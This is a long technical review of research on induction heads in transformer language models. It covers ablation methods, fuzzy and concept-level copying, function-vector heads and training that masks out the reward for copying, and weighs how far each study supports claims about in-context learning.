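In a model with MLP layers, the logits are no longer a sum of separate contributions from the heads, even with fixed attention patterns. An MLP neuron responds nonlinearly to its total input, so the effect of removing one head depends on the other heads' outputs.

Removing a head can make it look important when it isn't. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,\, x + c - 2)$, where $x$ carries useful information and a head always supplies $c = 2$. Removing the head makes the neuron output zero whenever $x$ is below 2, even though the head supplied only a constant. Replacing the head's output with its average would avoid this error, but Olsson's team set the output to zero.

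If a mechanism in an MLP layer uses two heads but works almost as well with either one alone, removing just one has little effect, so both can look unimportant.

The small MLP models also produced results that Olsson and colleagues could not explain. In the four-layer model, the effects of ablation were much less distinct than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. The six-layer attention-only model also had an anomalous head, which was not an induction head. It formed in the second half of training, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but considered the ablations only suggestive for models with MLPs.

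Later measurements show that MLP layers can matter even for simple copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effects of removing either the strongest induction head or the whole MLP block in the same layer from eight small public models. Removing the MLP block damaged synthetic copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP block is much larger than a head, so these results don't show that it is the more important part of the copying mechanism. But a large drop after removing an induction head doesn't mean that attention does the copying alone.

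### The cost of testing large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They estimated that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each ablation takes compute proportional to $N$, and they assumed the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. They also tested each ablation on 10,000 passages and repeated it for every snapshot.

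By this formula, the full set would take about 10,000 times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest full-scale one, which had 13 million parameters. The true ratio would be about 50,000, because the researchers' list of models shows the number of heads growing 50-fold, from 32 to 1,600, while the formula implies 10-fold growth.

Removing all the induction heads at once from a fully trained model would have taken far less compute, and later studies did this in models with billions of parameters. It would have provided some causal evidence about the large models, though it would not have shown how each head's role developed during training.

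### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded each of their six lines of evidence separately for each type of model. They also distinguished the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it. The table shows their grades for the timing evidence and the two interventions, and their overall grades.

| Evidence | Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
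|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some or most | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Some or most | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing heads | Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | None |
| Removing heads | Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| All six lines | Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
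| All six lines | Most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The hypothesis that attracted the most attention is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The researchers graded the evidence for it "medium", though it was mainly correlational and they warned that it could be confounded. That grade seems generous, because the timing of the improvement would look much the same whether the heads supplied most of it or only a substantial part.

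Later summaries often leave out these distinctions. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, attributes the general in-context learning ability of large language models to induction heads and mentions the evidence from small and large models together, without saying that it differs in kind. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites six lines of evidence that induction heads are a primary mechanism, also without separating small models from large ones. Yin and Steinhardt wrote in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that researchers widely considered induction heads the main driver of in-context learning.

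The original paper may have encouraged this reading. Its abstract calls the evidence "preliminary and indirect", but a main heading introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", without mentioning model size.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more careful account, describing the evidence for large models as primarily behavioural.

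Summaries can also change what "in-context learning" means. Aoyama and colleagues define it broadly as performing a task based on the input, then write that Olsson's team consider induction heads primarily responsible for it. But the ablations measured the token-loss difference, not few-shot accuracy. Even the strong causal result for small models therefore does not show that induction heads are responsible for learning a task from examples.

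## From literal copying to translation and pattern matching in larger models

Few-shot prompts seldom contain their own answers. After nine French words and their English translations, the translation of a tenth usually appears nowhere earlier in the text, so a head that only continues exact repeats can't supply it. To account for most in-context learning in large models, induction heads would have to do more than copy. Olsson and colleagues proposed that they follow a looser, "fuzzy" version of the rule:

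[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

Here A* is similar to A, and B* to B, but they need not be the same tokens. Suppose an English sentence contains "largest temple" and its German translation has reached "größte". A fuzzy induction head would match "größte" with "largest", attend to "temple" and raise the probability of "Tempel". The researchers compared this to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which handles a new case by finding the most similar earlier one and reusing its answer.

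### Matching by similarity

The two-layer circuit needs little change to match similar words as well as identical ones. It compares the current token with the token before each source position, so if earlier layers give similar words similar vectors, near matches also get a high score.

Suppose the score is 10 times the similarity between two vectors (the numbers here are invented). If one position has a similarity of 0.8 and 99 others have 0, the near match scores 8 and gets 97% of the attention. If one of the others is instead an exact match, it scores 10 and gets 88%, leaving 12% for the near match. A fuzzy head can therefore behave almost like a literal one when the text repeats itself exactly. Olsson and colleagues similarly noted that translating English into English is the same as copying.

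They also suggested another explanation for heads that do both. A head might copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where the same word in English and French may have similar representations. They could not test either explanation by reading the weights of models with MLP layers.

The output can be fuzzy too, since a head that translates must promote "Tempel" after attending to "temple". Scherlis reported a mild form of this in Redwood Research's two-layer models, where the induction head's OV circuit also matched some tokens with similar meanings.

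### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues presented three heads from their largest, 40-layer model as evidence for fuzzy induction. They classified all three as induction heads based on the random-token test.

| Head | Layer | Copying score (−1 to 1) | Prefix-matching score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
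| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researchers ran the literal copying head on the Harry Potter paragraph with its first few sentences repeated at the end. The head predicted recurring names, the phrase "a small son" and then the repeated sentences.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes a translation head processing one sentence about a temple in English, French and German. At each point in a translation, the head attends to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning comes next. Its attention does not move through those versions in a perfectly straight line, because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens each word takes.

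The pattern-matching head worked on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on the categories of the two words before it: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. The model has to predict the number at each colon. Every line has a colon, so matching that token alone cannot identify the right earlier line. The head also needs information about the two preceding words, which earlier layers must have moved to the colon's position. The matching in this task is fuzzy, but the head can copy the number exactly.

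At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish" rather than the one with "grey bird", even though the latter also contains "bird". Across similar problems, it placed about 65% of its attention from the colons on the correct positions. A head that used only the first word's category, month or colour, would place about 50% there, so this one probably used both words.

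The task looks like learning a small function from examples, as the researchers remarked, but a simple rule could produce the same figure. Suppose the head adds $s$ to the attention score for each word of the right kind, and the four types of line are equally common. The share of attention on the correct type is then

$$\frac{e^{2s}}{e^{2s} + 2e^{s} + 1} = \left(\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1}\right)^2$$

which equals 65% when $s$ is about 1.4. A modest bonus for each matching word is enough, and the head does not have to represent the four rules.

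The paper also places this head in layer 8 in its table of scores but in layer 26 in its description of the task. If these are two different heads, the scores of 0.69 and 0.94 may not belong to the head that achieved the 65%.

### Does passing the random-token test mean much?

The three examples were not a random sample. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, found the heads and designed the month-animal-colour-fruit task. The model has 1,600 heads. Olsson and colleagues wrote that they had come across many induction heads that translate, but they did not give a number. They also did not test whether removing any of the three heads made the model worse at the tasks.

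The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is low compared with the other two. It still indicates some copying, since a head that raised all 25 tokens in the test equally would score around −0.9. The missing start-of-sequence token may have lowered the score. But a head that translates well should promote the translation of the word it attends to, not the word itself, so it may fit the copying half of the definition less well as its translation improves.

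Even on the translated sentences, the head did not always directly raise the logit of the correct word, though its overall effect favoured the correct translation. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further, which is plausible because the head is in layer 7 of 40. If so, the head supplies only part of the translation, and a full explanation must also cover those later layers.

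The random-token test also doesn't show what a head mostly does in ordinary text. The literal copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so the score does not rank heads by how literal they are. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that narrow tests are often misleading about what a head does. They re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seemed to help more generally to repeat earlier content, by identifying what the text was about to mention.

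Luger and colleagues also measured how much attention each head pays to literal induction targets in ordinary text. They found this score useful for identifying induction heads but not for tracking fuzzy induction, because it counts only exact token matches. The random-token test has the same limitation, so it can miss a head that does only fuzzy induction.

Olsson and colleagues called the three examples anecdotal. They graded the argument "plausibility", for large models only, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. The examples show that a head can pass a test of literal copying and also do something more abstract. The wider hypothesis is therefore possible, but the examples don't measure how much such heads contribute to the token-loss difference.

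### Induction heads in public models

In the comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Lieberum gave head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as two clear examples of literal induction in public models. At almost every token in a repeat of the Harry Potter paragraph, these heads attended to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

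Nanda later used repeated random tokens to chart every head in about 40 open-source models in *Induction Mosaic*. The chart shows the heads' attention but not whether they copy tokens. Both surveys suggest that literal induction is common across models, but neither tested for translation or other fuzzy matching.

### Separate heads for tokens and concepts

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked whether the heads that copy tokens are the same ones that copy meanings. They studied four public models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They looked for heads that appeared to carry a whole word at once, rather than starting from attention patterns.

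For example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and added only "w". They also made a corrupted version by replacing everything in the first half, which left nothing to copy. Using a technique called patching, they then took one head's output at the last repeated random token, just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted version.

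If the head carries only the next token, the patch should help the model predict "w". If it carries the whole word, it should also help with "ax" one position later. The concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of that second token:

$$\text{concept-copying score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big)$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other entities, and $c_2$ is the second token of each. The token-copying score replaces the entity with random tokens and measures the increase for the first of them.

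The heads that scored highest on one measure were largely different from those that scored highest on the other. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. A head might also score well on concepts by copying any list of tokens several at a time, so the researchers measured the effect on the second of two random tokens. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for entities.

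However, the individual effects were tiny. The top concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by an average of only 0.11 percentage points, and it scored roughly ten times higher than the next head. These scores are useful for ranking heads, but removing many heads together gives stronger evidence.

The distinction between token-copying and concept-copying heads was less clear in their attention patterns. When the next word was "windowpane", token-copying heads tended to attend to its first token, "window", and concept-copying heads to its last, "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather information about the whole word at its last token. In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept copying at 0.44 with attention to the last token of a word. Some heads did both, including the model's third-strongest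 token-copying head.

### Removing one route at a time

To see what each group of heads does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list that stopped before its tenth entry. The second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. Another version used nonsense made of random tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary text and measured accuracy on the first token of the missing answer, using 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, the two groups had clearly different effects:

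| Task | Concept-copying heads removed | Token-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense | Little effect | Copying fails |
| Copying or capitalising English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model could still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. The researchers compared the model's two routes with human reading. In deep dyslexia, a patient may read "canary" as "parrot", apparently recognising the meaning without being able to sound out the letters.

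The models made similar errors. With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy a literary sentence exactly, but it kept most of the meaning. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", dropped a phrase and moved another. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. These were selected examples, and the other three models did not produce equivalent code. Pythia's version of the literary sentence lost much of the original meaning, except when the researchers removed only 16 heads instead of 32.

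The separation was also less clean outside the Llama models. Removing concept-copying heads from OLMo-2-7b damaged nonsense copying, and removing token-copying heads from Pythia-6.9b damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggested that the model's two kinds of copying might be partly fused because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Removing concept-copying heads from Llama-2-7b did less damage to translation when every word was a single token, so token-copying heads may help with meaning in such cases.

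Another patching experiment tested what information the concept-copying heads carry. The researchers took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads. Patching changed which word the model translated but not the output language, which a different group, the function-vector heads, appeared to control.

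As Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022, attention heads do copy meanings across languages, and removing these heads damages translation, which the 2022 demonstrations did not test. But the heads that matter most for translation are mostly different from those that matter most for literal copying. Among the leading concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, attention to the next token in repeated random text reached only about 0.20, whereas the 2022 translation head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85. The two studies weighted attention differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a search based on literal prefix matching would probably have missed many of these heads. Evidence that literal induction heads form early in training therefore doesn't automatically extend to heads that copy meanings.

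The two kinds of heads may still share an origin. Some of OLMo-2-7b's strongest concept-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, as if they had started out copying literally and then changed. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the distinction to another task, in which a model must keep using the right pronoun for a person after the text mentions someone else. Removing a small set of concept-copying heads caused large and consistent drops in accuracy.

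### Exact and fuzzy matches in one attention score

Separate groups of heads do not rule out a mixture of exact and fuzzy matching within a single head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, looked for such mixtures in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described the residual stream as a sum of features, which are directions that each correspond to a recognisable property of the text. An attention score then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

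$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, and $v_a$ is its direction. The formula leaves out a bias and the part of the stream that the features don't capture. In this form, exact induction is a large term that pairs "the current token is A" with "the previous token was A". Fuzzy induction pairs broader features in the same way.

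One of their prompts mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends at a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Literal matching would be enough here because the text repeats exactly, but the relevant heads also searched for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in about 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the exact match on "Mary" and the broader match on aunts and uncles contributed independently to the attention scores.

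Luger and colleagues used the same method on the head that matches rhymes. When the model processes "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, the head attends to the line break after an earlier "dream". The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then promotes another line break, as a literal induction head would.

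Luger's team also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and related terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". In this model, early-layer induction heads were often literal and middle-layer ones fuzzier. The pattern was somewhat different in Feucht and colleagues' models, where concept-copying heads clustered in the early-to-middle layers and token-copying heads were more scattered and more common in late ones. The studies used different models and definitions, so depth alone does not reliably distinguish the two kinds.

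## Tests in 2025 of whether induction heads drive few-shot learning

The 2022 ablations left open whether a large model needs induction heads to learn a task from worked examples. Ablations of two large models in 2024 suggested that it does, but two studies from 2025 suggested otherwise. One removed heads from trained models, as the 2024 work had, but distinguished induction heads from a second kind of head that partly resembles them. The other trained a model so that copying did little to lower its loss, and the model still learned many tasks from examples.

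### Removing induction heads from large models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the public models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head for prefix matching on random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages over ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, this removed about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

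Some of their tasks used meaningless labels, so that the models had to rely on the examples. In one, a string of four letters gets the label "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as "X H X H" does, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would give 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows:

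| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The researchers then left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, such as attention from a colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. Blocking it in the top 3% of heads cut accuracy on the letter task to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM, where it lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did. The heads therefore seem to contribute to these artificial tasks mainly through that pattern. The researchers did not test blocking on ordinary language tasks.

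Researchers removed induction heads from models and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification tasks. In Llama, on a task that involved telling subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of the heads cut this gain by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On a sentiment task, removing induction heads eliminated the gain. On hate-speech detection, there was no such gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

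These are large effects on few-shot accuracy itself. But every task had only a few possible answers, which the prompt showed repeatedly. A head can help with such a task by attending from the last colon to earlier labels. In a prompt that Crosbie and Shutova examined, Llama's strongest induction head did this, attending most to the correct label. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt. The researchers also did not check whether the heads they removed had a second function.

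### Heads that encode the task

To complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then recall the right one from its weights. In 2023 and 2024, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues separately found that a vector encoding the task can be extracted from a model's activations. Adding this vector to the activations on a different prompt makes the model perform the task even without useful examples. Todd's team called it a function vector, and function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs carry it.

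Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt used Todd's method to find these heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. For each task, they first averaged a head's output over many correctly labelled prompts. The average loses the details of any one prompt, such as which countries it mentions, and keeps what the prompts have in common. They then shuffled the answers, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the rule. Finally, they ran the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average:

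$$\text{function-vector score} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled})$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is its average for the task. A head scores highly if its average output alone makes the model more likely to answer correctly.

To check whether such heads encode tasks, Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling. Pythia 2.8B was the exception. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) locates the heads in the same way but extracts a vector from each prompt to study what each example contributes.

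### Twelve models and an ablation "with exclusion"

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads tended to be slightly deeper in the network.

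The overlap figures are less informative for the smallest models. Pythia 70M has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and several other models have fewer than 150. The induction and function-vector scores were also correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads will therefore tend to remove some heads that also help encode the task.

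The researchers first removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring on each measure, without correcting for overlap between the two sets. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance most, particularly in larger models, but removing induction heads still hurt it more than removing random heads. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, probably because the two sets increasingly contained the same heads.

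They then repeated the experiment with what they called exclusion, skipping any head in the top 2% for function vectors when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap widened with model size. In Pythia 70M, the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

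This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The induction score describes where a head attends on random tokens, whereas the function-vector score measures how much a head's output helps with few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation tests. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, so the result does not depend on particular prompts. Even so, one would expect heads selected for helping with few-shot tasks to matter more on such tasks. Exclusion strengthens the bias because it leaves intact the induction heads that had shown the largest few-shot effects.

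The experiment shows that being able to match prefixes on random tokens does not make a head important for few-shot learning in these larger models, and that many of the important heads are not among the strongest induction heads. It does not rule out a contribution from induction, because a head that performs induction and also supports few-shot learning might need the first to do the second.

### Why the earlier results looked different

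Yin and Steinhardt gave three reasons for the conflict with earlier work: a different measure of in-context learning, the unnoticed correlation between the two kinds of heads, and the small models used in the original studies. They considered the difference in measure the most important. When they applied exclusion and recorded the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew.

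In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had no clear effect on the token-loss difference beyond the effect of removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had found strong effects in small attention-only models, but in the newer tests the models had MLP layers and the other heads' attention patterns were free to change.

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so the choice of measure cannot explain the conflict with their results. Some of the induction heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads, but nobody has reported repeating their experiment with those heads excluded from the removal. The tasks may also explain part of the conflict. A head that attends to earlier labels is useful when the answer is "Foo" or "Bar", but much less useful when the answer is the capital of a country that the examples do not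 mention.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on three 36-layer models with a 3-billion-parameter design. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third applied one block of eight layers twice in each pass. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

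The results agreed with those of 2025. In every model, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference. But when the researchers removed a larger share of the heads, the loss of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how a model gets its depth. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

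Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain why the two measures disagree. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing along the passage. A constant increase cancels out in the token-loss difference. If a model's losses are 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, adding 0.3 to both leaves the difference at 0.4. Adding 0.05 to the first and 0.25 to the second halves the difference to 0.2, although the total damage is smaller. A component can therefore matter throughout a text and barely affect this measure. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads even at late positions.

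### Function-vector heads that began as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards.

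Many heads that eventually became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on. Their induction scores later fell while their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

They offered two conjectures. The first is that a head learns to match and copy, and training then turns it into something more useful. This fits the order of events but doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other mechanism, and its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. The ablations are evidence against the second conjecture, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harmed few-shot learning.

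Neither conjecture follows from the observations alone, since a head might pass through an induction stage without needing it. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this directly by removing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still formed.

### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to running that test. They trained a model with a method they called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The method leaves the training text intact but omits some tokens from the loss. It skips the token at position $j$ if that token and the one before it have already appeared together:

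$$\text{masked positions} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In the sentence "Mr Dursley saw Mr Potter and Mr Dursley waved", with each word as one token, the method masks only the second "Dursley", because "Mr Dursley" has occurred before. The model still receives that word as input, but its prediction of the word doesn't affect the weights. The repeats of "Mr" are not masked, because a different word precedes each of them.

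The loss also includes "Potter", which an induction head would get wrong by predicting "Dursley". More generally, whenever the loss includes a token that follows a repeated one, that token differs from every earlier continuation. HAPAX therefore stops rewarding simple induction and also discourages copying, because the loss still includes all the cases where induction fails.

The researchers trained a normal model and a HAPAX model from scratch, each with a billion parameters, using the Pythia settings and 41.7 billion tokens. The mask covered 31.7% of those tokens. By the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. To test whether having less training signal caused the drop, they trained another model with the same number of masked tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model scored 93.5% on random repetition, compared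 with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

Induction heads were rarer and weaker in the HAPAX model than in the normal one. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, its score rose gradually, and the abrupt phase change did not occur. Of the ten HAPAX heads that matched prefixes best, six lowered the probability of the token that a copying head would promote.

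Şahin and colleagues had first tried more direct methods. When they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual target. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head that became a strong induction head, and the model ended up with about three times as many of these heads as usual. A model can apparently replace induction heads easily as long as copying lowers its loss. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) similarly reports that after changes to the training data of Pythia 160M, some induction heads became weaker while others became stronger.

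### Few-shot accuracy under HAPAX

Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks in which the model must generate an answer, such as a capital city, a past tense or a translation. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in the examples by chance. For instance, one task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which none of the five examples had the same answer as the question.

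| Tasks (number) | Normal, standard test | HAPAX, standard test | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
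| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On average, the HAPAX model did about as well as the normal model in the standard test, and better when the answer was absent from the examples. On the instrument task, the normal model's score fell from 23.9% to zero when the researchers kept the answer out, so it had apparently been reusing instruments from the examples.

Each average favours one of the two models. The standard test rewards repeating earlier answers. In the second test, every earlier answer is wrong, which favours a model trained not to repeat them. Sentiment classification is an extreme case because it has only two labels, so excluding the right one means that all five examples show the wrong one. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% on this version and the normal model 2.7%, but the HAPAX model could have scored higher because it repeats less, without being any better at classifying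 sentiment.

The fairest comparisons are the translation and word-form tasks, where the answer rarely appears in the examples and the two tests give nearly identical results. The HAPAX model did somewhat better on both groups of tasks. A model can therefore learn such tasks from examples without an abrupt rise of induction heads, at least to the level of skill these models reached.

The normal model translated only 1.7% of Polish words correctly and the HAPAX model 2.2%, too few to reveal much about either model. Training also ended at step 19,900, not long after function-vector heads appear in Pythia models. Şahin and colleagues confirmed that function-vector heads formed under HAPAX and that removing them reduced accuracy, but the experiment could not show whether induction heads would have helped the function-vector heads develop further.

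On the three tasks that use whole sentences or passages, the HAPAX model did far worse than the normal model in the standard test. Its accuracy on sentiment was 17.4%, against 64.6%. The examples in ordinary few-shot classification are meant to show the available labels, so a model that avoids reusing them is at a disadvantage. This agrees with Crosbie and Shutova, who found large effects on tasks of this type. The HAPAX model also did badly when the task was to pick an item from the prompt. It correctly chose the first of three listed words only 19.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the normal model.

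The HAPAX model also kept some ability to copy. If the normal model still scored about 94% on random repetition at the end of training, a 66% drop puts the HAPAX model at roughly 30%, up from 13.3% at step 5,000. A weak form of induction could still have helped few-shot learning develop.

A stricter version of the mask also skipped tokens that resembled earlier ones, such as the same word with or without a leading space. It cut random repetition by 89% but lowered average accuracy in the standard test to 10.9%. Because it masked 52.5% of the tokens, the researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from having fewer tokens to learn from. Translation accuracy still rose to 7.9%, higher than either other model's.

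The main comparison used one random seed. Two more pairs of models, trained with different seeds, hardware and numerical precision, showed the same general patterns. In these pairs, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until about step 3,000, then rose in both the normal and HAPAX models. The normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked by step 1,600. Some of the early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt observed may therefore have come from copying labels.

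A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, performed similarly overall in the standard test, with the normal model scoring 23.0% and HAPAX 25.2%. HAPAX was still weaker on whole-sentence tasks, scoring 23.2% against the normal model's 41.2%.

Few-shot learning in a normal model still seems to depend on part of the induction circuit. Removing just two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy on these tasks close to zero, whereas the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually. The two models therefore reached similar accuracy in different ways. This does not show that the normal model relied on induction heads, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

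### What the token-loss difference measures

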